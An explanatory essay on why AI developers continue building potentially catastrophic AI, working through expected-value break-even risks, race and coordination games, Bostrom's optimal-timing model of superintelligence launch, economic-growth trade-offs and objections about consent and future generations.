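# Why rational actors keep developing a technology they think may be dangerous: expected benefits, risk and competition in AI development

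## What is the argument for continuing, and what does it assume?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, known as the frontier. Several of their leaders have warned publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning an outcome that destroys or permanently cripples humanity's prospects. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, reprinted by Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, asking the world to treat "the risk of extinction from A.I." as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies have continued to compete to build stronger systems since then.

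Outsiders find it hard to understand why people who warn about AI keep developing it. In September 2026 Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, asked what such a warning can mean when the person giving it is competing to make the technology stronger. A statement in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) criticizes Anthropic directly. Its signatories write that the company warns that AI able to improve itself could escape human control, "yet races to build it first".

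People who carry on usually defend the choice with some mixture of five claims. In a developer's own voice they run:

1. The benefits of success are very large.
2. The chance of catastrophe is low enough to accept.
3. Others will go ahead if we stop.
4. We will do it more safely than they would.
5. If we make mistakes, we can correct them later.

These belong to two different arguments. The first two, if true, justify building advanced AI even if nobody else were trying to. The third and fourth can justify building it even if AI development as a whole is expected to do the world more harm than good. The fifth supports both arguments.

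Either argument might persuade a rational actor, in the thin sense economists use, of someone who chooses the best available action given their goals and beliefs. Such a person can still have bad goals or false beliefs, and several rational actors choosing at once can produce a bad result.

### Building with no rival in sight

The first two premises meet in a calculation of expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. Write B for the gain if AI goes well, L for the loss if it ends in catastrophe and p for the probability of catastrophe, and count never building it as zero. The expected value of building is then

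(1 − p) × B − p × L

which is above zero whenever p is smaller than B / (B + L).

Suppose success has a value of B = 100 and catastrophe a loss of L = 1,000. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, the expected value of building is 95 − 50 = 45, so a rational actor builds. At 10% it is 90 − 100 = −10, so a rational actor does not. The break-even risk is one in eleven, about 9%. Whether a risk is low enough to accept therefore depends on how good success would be, and someone who expects large enough benefits can accept almost any risk.

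Ideas of the benefits do run grand. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He adds that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, which is a way of saying that delay has victims too. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate how much risk gains of this kind would justify.)

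Estimates of p vary enormously, partly because people are estimating different things. The most carefully specified figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey run from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked AI experts how likely AI was to directly cause a disaster that kills over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 10% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. Unlike the definition of catastrophe used above, this one includes disasters from which the survivors could rebuild and excludes a permanent loss of human control that kills few people.

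Other estimates are less clearly defined. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports estimates of 10 to 25% from Amodei and 10 to 20% from Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, but doesn't say when either man gave his figure. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two higher estimates of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

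The wider research community was less worried when last surveyed on a large scale, in 2023. The 1,321 AI researchers who responded gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is far above the median, which suggests that a minority gave very high estimates. The survey is three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

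All of these are guesses, but the formula shows what each one commits a person to. Someone who puts the risk at 25% and favours building on the first two premises alone must think success would be at least a third as good as catastrophe would be bad. At 10%, the required fraction is a ninth. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI critics Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares such risks with those accepted by bridge engineers, who aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. A defender can fairly reply that bridges don't offer benefits like curing cancer, but that reply relies heavily on the first premise.

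Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating p as a fixed number. He rejects the image of "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build and how societies govern. He is surely right about that, but it counts against haste at least as much as it counts in favour of building. If care lowers p, a positive expected value at today's p shows only that building is better than never building. It doesn't show whether building slowly is better than building fast.

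### Building because a rival will

The best-known statement of the third premise comes from Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI systems. In May 2023 he told the New York Times that he regretted his life's work because of how people might misuse it, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse": "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Fortune, 2023). Musk put it more cheerfully in June 2025, in remarks quoted on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. He said AI was "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather take part than watch. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the same reasoning to countries. "We can't pause," he said, according to Axios. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

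If the third premise holds alone, the same technology arrives at the same time whoever builds it, so one more builder leaves the world no better off. The only reasons left for joining in are private ones such as money, curiosity or a place in history. Hinton's word "excuse" is exact because the premise removes a reason for blame without giving a reason to act. The fourth premise provides that reason. Soares, writing as So8res (2026), combines the two premises in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* when he sums up the companies' position as being that they "can't stop the train" but can "race more safely than the competition".

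Extending the earlier example shows how this argument differs from the first. Suppose that whichever developer gets to advanced AI first settles the outcome for everyone, and that we would run a 20% risk of catastrophe and our rival 30%. With B and L as before, our getting there first is worth 80 − 200 = −120, and the rival's is worth 70 − 300 = −230. Both values are negative, so the world would be better off if neither of us got there. Yet if the rival is certain to go ahead, and continuing means that we get there first, then continuing (−120) is better than stopping (−230). Because B and L are the same whoever gets there first, the choice depends only on whose p is lower.

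The answer can change if the rival is not certain to proceed. If the rival has only a 50% chance of going ahead, stopping is worth half of −230, or −115, slightly better than the −120 from continuing. The break-even probability is 52%, and it rises quickly as our safety advantage shrinks. If our own risk were 28% instead of 20%, continuing would make sense only if the rival were at least about 90% likely to proceed. The argument therefore requires confidence both that the rival will build and that the rival is appreciably more dangerous.

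The second assumption is easy for a developer to believe about itself. Every developer can think itself the safest, but at most one can be right. Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic in 2026 after almost two years, argues in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that when a company's staff sincerely believe it is more likely than its competitors to do good, keeping it ahead starts to look like altruism, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. In the example, a developer that cuts corners to stay ahead raises its own p, which narrows the gap that justified its taking part.

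### When every developer reasons this way

The rival in that example had a fixed probability of going ahead, but real rivals face the same kind of choice, and each considers what the other might do. Game theorists analyze such situations by listing what each side gets from every combination of choices, then looking for an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no actor gains by changing its own choice alone, even if the outcome is bad for all of them.

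Two developers, X and Y, can each hold back or race. Racing means advancing capability as fast as possible, with some loss of safety. In each cell of the table, the first number is X's payoff and the second is Y's.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Y holds back | Y races |
|---|---|---|
| **X holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **X races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Y holds back, X gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If Y races, X gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. X does better by racing whatever Y does, and the same is true for Y, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is called a prisoner's dilemma. Neither developer has made a mistake, given its goals and beliefs.

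A developer that races against a restrained rival still wins, but it also faces whatever danger its hurry creates. Lowering the value of that win from 4 to 2, with the other figures unchanged, accounts for this danger.

**Coordination game**

| | Y holds back | Y races |
|---|---|---|
| **X holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **X races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Y holds back, X now prefers to hold back too (3 against 2), but if Y races, X still prefers to race (1 against 0). Y's preferences are the same, so this is a coordination game, also called a stag hunt. It has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race, and which one the developers reach depends on what they expect of each other. With these numbers, X should hold back if it thinks Y is more likely than not to do the same.

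In the coordination game, good evidence that its rival is holding back is enough to make a developer hold back too. Such evidence doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a developer does best by racing even when it knows its rival has stopped. Only something that changes the payoffs, such as an enforceable penalty, will help there. Altman and Amodei's calls in September 2026 for a joint slowdown make sense in either game, because in both tables each developer gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race.

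Bessent's remark is harder to classify. "Because the Chinese won't pause" fits a coordination game because it makes the rival's conduct the reason for racing. But he went on to say that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". An official who thinks so much depends on who leads may well want to race whether China pauses or not.

The same reasoning applies to individuals. An engineer at OpenAI may think that the company will endanger the world with or without them, that Google would do it if OpenAI closed, and that the salary is very good. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this account on their site and think it contains some truth, but they think ordinary over-optimism explains more, along with a professional culture that has grown used to quoting double-digit odds of disaster. If they are right, the problem is developers' beliefs, and a perfectly rational actor with those beliefs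 would do no better.

### Moving between the two arguments

In practice, people who argue for continuing rarely say whether they are relying on AI's benefits or on competition. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Humanity goes without the benefits only if stopping really does prevent the technology from being developed. Authoritarian powers get it first only if development continues elsewhere, in which case benefits such as new cures may still arrive from somebody else. The sentence can be read as a reasonable argument that stopping is bad either way, but it then has to be shown both that the benefits outweigh the risk and that rivals would do worse. Otherwise, speakers can answer an objection to one argument by switching to the other, for example by bringing up China when someone objects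 that a 25% risk is too high, or cancer when someone doubts that China would press on alone.

Amodei's November essay combines the two arguments more closely. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe AI is possible. He adds in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was not possible. That promise fits the first argument but is hard to reconcile with the second. Someone who relies only on the third and fourth premises would have no reason to stop on learning that their own risk is 60%, as long as the rival's is 70%.

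Altman made a similar promise to Shontell, saying that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would defy his investors if he needed to pause or stop development. Taken literally, this rejects the second premise, since any risk above zero is a gamble. His argument then depends on the fifth premise, that OpenAI can keep building, recognise the dangerous point before reaching it, and halt. Some of the forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed had a comparable hope for society, and expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before one could kill a tenth of the world's population.

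But the fifth premise, that we would stop in time, is hard to reconcile with the third, that others will go ahead whatever we do. If the third is true, stopping later would correct only our own mistakes and give the lead to the developers whose carelessness was our reason for taking part. Stopping in time protects the world only if rivals would stop too, and a developer who believes they would has much less reason to race them now.

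## How large a risk of catastrophe can expected benefits justify?

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on the argument from benefits. Bostrom, whose earlier work helped to make human extinction through AI a subject of serious study, asks when people alive today should want superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to arrive. He starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day without it. In reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He thinks building superintelligence is closer to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of the disease than to Russian roulette, the comparison other critics have made.

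His calculations use a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts the interests of future people whose existence depends on our choice. The choice between these views affects the answer more than almost any number in the paper.

### Launch now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, the world either launches superintelligence today or never does. Never launching leaves the average person about 40 more years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). A successful launch brings medicine that holds everybody's risk of death at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. A failed launch kills everyone at once. If x is the probability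 of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

This is the break-even formula B / (B + L) with years of life as the unit. The average person would lose 40 years in a catastrophe, so L is 40, and would gain 1,360 from success, so B is 1,360. The gain is therefore 34 times the loss, whereas in the earlier example with a break-even risk of 9%, the loss was ten times the gain. The loss is so small here because the model leaves out everyone not yet born, and people now alive have an average of only 40 years each to lose.

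The 1,400 years are speculative, but the result doesn't need all of them. If success gave people 200 years, the break-even risk would still be 80%. Bostrom also tries a far more modest case, in which people get 60 years instead of 40, and there the break-even risk is 33%. His general formula lets life get better as well as longer:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. With a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so m₀ is 1/40 and, in the 1,400-year case, m₁ is 1/1,400. Making life twice as good raises the break-even risk from 33% to 67% in the 60-year case. In the 1,400-year case it rises only from 97.1% to 98.6%, because it is already close to 100%.

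This model includes no outcome worse than death. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that AI serving a powerful few could hold everyone else in permanent servitude. Counting such outcomes would lower the acceptable risk. On the other side, Bostrom notes that his x is the chance that everyone dies, and an AI that escaped human control might leave many people alive, so the acceptable chance of losing control could be higher than the acceptable chance of extinction.

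### Waiting for safer AI

Almost nobody proposes never building superintelligence. Bostrom thinks even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban with no end date, seem to favour building it after some very long delay. The practical choice is between building it now and later, so most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch.

He assumes that safety research cuts the risk of a failed launch by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying at the existing rate of 2.5% a year. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it to 18%, which adds two percentage points to everyone's chance of surviving the launch. But each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, and an immediate launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so waiting also subtracts two points. The two effects roughly cancel out, so 20% is about the right risk at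 which to launch. At a 50% risk, waiting a year gains five points and loses 1.25, so waiting is clearly better. At 5%, it gains half a point and loses 2.4, so launching is better.

If p₀ is the risk today and r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it (about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year), the best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

and a negative answer means launching now. The same rule can be put as a threshold: wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). The table gives this threshold for several rates of safety progress, followed by Bostrom's best delays for five starting risks.

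| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | now | now | now | now | now |
| 1% | 69% | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
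| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, a misprint that a commenter found by rebuilding the model.)

In the column that starts at 50%, it is best to launch early if progress is either very slow or very fast. When the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting a year gains half a point and loses more than a point, so it isn't worthwhile. When the risk falls by 90% a year, the first year of waiting is very valuable, but after 1.7 years the risk is down to 1% and little remains to be gained. Long waits are best at rates in between, where each year still reduces the risk enough to justify waiting, but it takes many years to bring the risk down to a low level.

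The paper recommends delaying launch for years at levels of risk that some people in the field have quoted, although critics call it accelerationist. If launching today carried a 25% risk, Amodei's upper figure, and safety work cut that risk by 10% a year, the best delay would be nearly three years. At Irving's figure of 50%, it would be more than nine years.

Much depends, then, on how fast safety work reduces the risk, and nobody has a good way to measure that. The model also takes this rate as given, so according to the table, a world that had made no safety progress would do best to launch at once, with a 95% risk of killing everyone. But slow progress is at least as good a reason to spend more on safety as it is to launch. In 2025, the economist Charles Jones modeled how much to spend. According to *AI Risk in Race*, a thesis that builds on his work, he finds that an extinction risk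 of around 1% justifies spending around 2% of GDP on reducing it.

The model also overstates the loss from short delays. Its constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives people the right life expectancy, but it puts too many of their deaths in the next few years, because most people now alive are young or middle-aged. The 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites amount to 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion. At that rate, waiting a year when the risk is 20% still gains two percentage points but loses only 0.6. If safety improves by 10% a year, the threshold for launching drops from 19% to about 6%. Even allowing for the ageing of today's population, reducing the risk from 20% to the threshold would take around ten years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's table.

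### Impatience, better lives and caution

So far every year of life has counted equally, however distant. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 more years is worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 more years is worth about 18, so success is less than twice as good as life today. Discounting therefore lowers the break-even risk for launching now rather than never from 97% to 44%. Any plausible change to the 1,400-year estimate would have a much smaller effect.

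The delays also get longer. With a starting risk of 50% and safety improving by 1% a year, Bostrom's answer changes from launching now to waiting 29 years. With a starting risk of 20% and safety improving by 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years.

Assuming that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today has the opposite effect, raising the break-even risk to 72% and eliminating the 2.6-year wait. If life after launch is good enough, impatience becomes a reason to launch sooner, because impatient people want the better life soon.

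Bostrom then adjusts for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, which suggests that later years add less value than earlier ones. He uses a typical estimate from health economics of how quickly the value of extra years declines. This lowers the break-even risk to about 61% and restores a wait of 1.1 years in the example that starts at 20% risk. But the adjustment is mild, since someone with these preferences would refuse the coin toss but still accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. Readers who find that reckless will probably find the paper's acceptable risks too high as well.

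With all these adjustments, the risk at the recommended launch time is still large. If safety improves by 10% a year and the starting risk is 50% or more, the risk at launch is about 21%. If safety improves by 50% a year, it is about 4%.

If waiting makes AI safer, however, there is a limit to the risk that even an infinitely good future can justify. Bostrom shows in an appendix that as life after the launch gets better, the highest acceptable risk rises only towards a ceiling. With a 3% discount rate and 10% yearly safety progress, that ceiling is about 34%. If the risk is higher, it is better to wait, because waiting improves the chance of reaching that future.

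### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may not advance at a steady pace. Researchers can learn only so much about a system that doesn't exist yet, and Bostrom expects a burst of progress once they can study the system itself and use it in the research. They would solve the easy problems first, and progress would then slow.

One of his scenarios puts artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he uses loosely for AI on the threshold of superintelligence, five years away. Until then, safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 10% for five years and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best plan is to hold the finished system back for just under four months before deploying it widely. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 50% and three years if it starts at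 80%.

Bostrom next lets the decision-maker speed up AGI development as well. In the same scenario with a 20% risk, the best plan is to skip the five years of waiting, build AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years, so superintelligence arrives 3.7 years ahead of schedule. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning moving quickly towards AGI and being ready to slow down just before deploying it.

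The advice to hurry depends heavily on the burst of safety progress, whose size Bostrom chose for illustration. It also assumes that whoever builds a capable system first is free to pause before deploying it fully. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading developer is currently only a few months ahead, which would not cover a pause of 1.3 years, and a developer who expects a large reward for being first will be reluctant to give up even those months. A world that hurried and then found it couldn't pause would have lost five years of safety work and gained nothing in return. Bostrom warns that badly made pauses could do more harm than good, and he says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

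Curing ageing without superintelligence would also reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, since most people alive now could still expect to live to see it. A commenter complained that he models safety progress in detail but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. Bostrom replied, without offering a number, that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If it did, some of the benefits that people cite as a reason to hurry would instead favour taking more time.

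### When the benefit is money

AI companies promise economic growth as well as longer lives, and growth justifies much less risk. Jones showed why in an earlier paper, "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). Houlden's summary, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), sets out a simple version in which society can switch AI on for as long as it likes. While AI is on, the economy grows unusually fast and humanity faces the same risk of extinction each year. When society switches it off, both the fast growth and the risk stop.

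Suppose AI brings growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, and that at today's incomes people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Another year of AI then adds a tenth of a year's consumption, while the extinction risk is an expected loss of 1% of the value of life, or 0.06 of a year's consumption. The gain is larger, so AI is worth leaving on at first. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption, and they should switch AI off when it is worth ten times what they consume in a year.

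When people should switch AI off depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Take two cases with the same growth rate and yearly extinction risk. If every doubling of income is worth as much as the last, people should leave AI on for 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have run a total extinction risk of 33%. If each doubling is worth only half as much as the one before, they should switch it off after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of about 4%.

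In the second case, even limitless wealth has only modest value, because the value of all future doublings adds up to a finite amount. If a single gamble could make everyone infinitely rich, the largest risk worth taking would be 14%.

If the same gamble would also double everyone's remaining years, the largest acceptable risk rises from 14% to 57%, ignoring discounting. A rich person gains little from more spending, but extra years hold their value much better because life is what the gamble puts at stake. Bostrom reports the same pattern in Jones's full results, where the acceptable risk rises greatly once AI can lower mortality. Economic growth alone therefore probably can't justify risks of 10% or 20%, as some people argue it does. Justifying them would also require cures that wouldn't arrive without taking the risk.

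### Do future people count?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Häggström was most struck that Bostrom counted only people alive today, after years of writing about the enormous number who might live in the far future. On the impersonal view, the main loss from extinction would be those potential lives.

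Bostrom told commenters that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may deserve a seat in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which several moral theories share influence, and that working out what each theory implies is normal practice in philosophy. Häggström regards the paper's stated limits as a deniability clause that lets Bostrom publish an alarming conclusion and then disown it when challenged. He also thinks a researcher is responsible for which half of a problem he chooses to publish first. In reply to a commenter with a similar worry, Bostrom accepted that people might well quote the paper without its limits.

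A model by Binder (2021), which Bostrom cites, shows how much the missing half matters. Binder looks for the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of long-term survival. Waiting makes the launch safer, but it leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war and biological weapons, that superintelligence might remove. The yearly rate of extinction from those dangers is the background hazard. Humanity should wait as long as the chance of a successful launch is growing by a larger percentage each year than the background hazard, and launch when the two are equal. If h is the background hazard and the risk from AI falls steadily at rate r, that moment comes when the risk has dropped to

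h / (h + r)

Binder's rule is almost the same as Bostrom's threshold, but it uses humanity's yearly chance of extinction instead of a person's yearly chance of death, which is far higher. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year and safety improves by 10% a year, the risk at which to launch is just under 1% under Binder's rule and 19% under Bostrom's. Starting from a risk of 20%, the wait is 29 years under Binder's rule and eight months under Bostrom's.

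The impersonal view doesn't always favour delay. With a background hazard of 1% a year, the threshold rises to about 9% and the wait shrinks to eight years. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk* argues that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and to increase the total if AI risk is comparatively low. But the lost time itself matters very little on this view. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. If humanity could last a billion years, a delay of ten million would use up only 1% of that time, and cutting the risk of extinction by slightly more than one percentage point would make up for it.

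Hardly anyone holds either view purely. One commenter on Bostrom's post noted that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Another replied that birth rates are falling and emissions are still rising, which doesn't suggest deep concern for future generations. Bostrom thinks governments act more as if they cared only about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. He is probably right, but even a little concern for the future changes his results. A commenter reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. That would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%, and these people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

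### Who agreed to the operation?

Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Surgeons need it from their patients, and the choice of when to launch superintelligence would put every life on Earth at risk. He also doubts that people share the values in the model. He expects the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

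Bostrom had a similar exchange with a commenter, who said that the surgery comparison left no place for the patient's own wishes. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that somebody can still study the trade-offs to help them choose. He added that the real decision will probably come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate, and that people who want to influence it still need to know what is at stake.

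This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give any developer permission to act on the result. A sick person may accept a 20% risk of dying in surgery, but that doesn't entitle the surgeon to impose the same risk on people who haven't agreed to it.

Defenders of speed can reply that people dying of diseases that AI might cure haven't consented to a delay either. Whether the two cases are alike depends on whether withholding a benefit is the same as doing harm, which commenters on the paper debated. One said that anyone who blocked the development of a cure he needed would have harmed him. Another contrasted a scientist who harms nobody by retiring a year before they would have discovered a cure with a factory whose pollution causes cancer. Launching a system that may kill people looks more like the factory. Banning others from looking for a cure falls somewhere between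 the two, so a government that forces a delay also needs a justification, though a weaker one than a company that imposes a risk of extinction. A solid majority vote would help justify either choice, but it would still let some people risk the lives of others who had voted against it.

### What an average hides

Bostrom's model describes an average person, but individuals would want very different things. A healthy 22-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom's imagined medicine would give everyone. Waiting a year lowers that person's chance of survival by almost nothing, so it is worth waiting as long as safety is still improving noticeably. An 80-year-old has roughly a 6% chance of dying within the year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year adds two percentage points to the 80-year-old's chance of survival through greater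 safety, but the chance of dying in the meantime takes away nearly five.

Other things equal, Bostrom thinks the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait for better odds. He argues that giving extra weight to the interests of the worst off, as many ethicists do, would usually bring the best launch date forward. He also considers the view that a life is more or less complete at about 70 and that further years add little. That would make the best date much later, because a failed launch would deprive the young of a full life, while a successful one would add little to the lives of the old. He rejects this view, arguing that old people's extra years seem less valuable today mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

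His argument for the poor assumes that they would get the medicine, which several commenters doubted. Average life expectancy can rise even if most people gain nothing. If treatment let 1% of people live 1,400 years while the other 99% still lived 40, the average would rise to almost 54 years. Launching would then increase average life expectancy at any risk of catastrophe below 25%, even though 99% of people would bear that risk without gaining any extra years.

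In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe in his model could also stand for the fraction of humanity expected to die. A commenter applied this reading to the 97% figure, asking readers to imagine a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and would give the remaining 3% lives of 1,400 years. The average is 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 expected without the launch. The launch is therefore worthwhile under the simple model, though almost everyone would find it horrifying.

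Bostrom answered that the model "is not meant to show" that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that describing it that way could be highly misleading. Under its assumptions, the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level. It doesn't account for how the years are distributed or whether later years are worth less. Bostrom also thought there could be a moral difference between killing part of the population by lottery and allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers were the same. A lottery leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives, which some people object to even if everyone started with equal chances.

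The commenter accepted the correction about the 97% but thought the same problem affected the later models. With a starting risk of 50% and safety improving by 5% a year, Bostrom's timing model recommends launching while the risk is still 32%. Someone who counts only existing people and cares only about the average should be equally willing to accept the certain death of 32% of humanity. Most people would recoil from that. But if future generations matter at all, the certain loss has a great advantage over the gamble, because it leaves 68% of humanity alive to carry on.

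## Why does competition make each developer go faster than all would choose together?

Bostrom models the launch of superintelligence as one decision made for everyone, but several companies each choose their own speed, and two forces push each of them to go faster than they would all choose together. First, a company that speeds up puts everybody in more danger but takes into account only the added danger to itself. The added danger to others is the hazard externality, where hazard is the rate at which catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. The second force is the prize, meaning the extra gain from reaching a capability before rivals do. Speed can win the prize for one company, but if all of them speed up equally, each has the same chance of winning as before.

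Both forces make companies hurry, so it is hard to tell them apart by watching companies. The difference matters because each force has its own remedy. Making companies pay for the danger they impose on others would reduce the externality, while an agreement to share the winnings would shrink the prize.

### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of a race to AI. Several teams compete to finish first. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

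A team gets 1 if it succeeds, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When the maximum capability µ is large, differences in skill usually outweigh anything a team could gain by dropping its precautions.

When two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1 and neither knows either team's capability, both choose the same safety level, s, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point. Winning is worth s, so this raises the team's expected value by s points. But the team already had a 50% chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now one point more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected value by half a point. Cutting safety therefore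 benefits the team as long as s is above one half. The teams reach equilibrium at one half, where the risk of disaster is 50%.

With n teams, the equilibrium safety level is

s = µ / (e × n)

or total safety if this comes to more than 1. Five teams choose a safety level of 20%, for an 80% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity in the two-team case brings both teams back to total safety.

Both teams end up worse off than if they had both taken full precautions. Each has a 50% chance of winning a project that has a 50% chance of working, so its expected payoff is 0.25 instead of 0.5. Cutting safety didn't improve either team's chance of winning, because both cut it by the same amount.

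These teams have a reason to cut corners only because each prefers winning to having another team win. Without this enmity, they all choose total safety, even though the externality remains, since a careless winner would still ruin everyone else's prospects along with its own.

Shrinking the prize should therefore make a race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to let teams pledge a share of any winnings to good causes. Suppose our two teams each pledge half, and value money donated by either team at half as much as money they keep. Winning is then worth 0.75 instead of 1, and losing to a successful rival is worth 0.25 instead of 0. By the paper's formulas, safety rises from 50% to 75%, and each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.375. But the teams have to trust the pledge, and a company that had won such a race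 might be powerful enough to break it.

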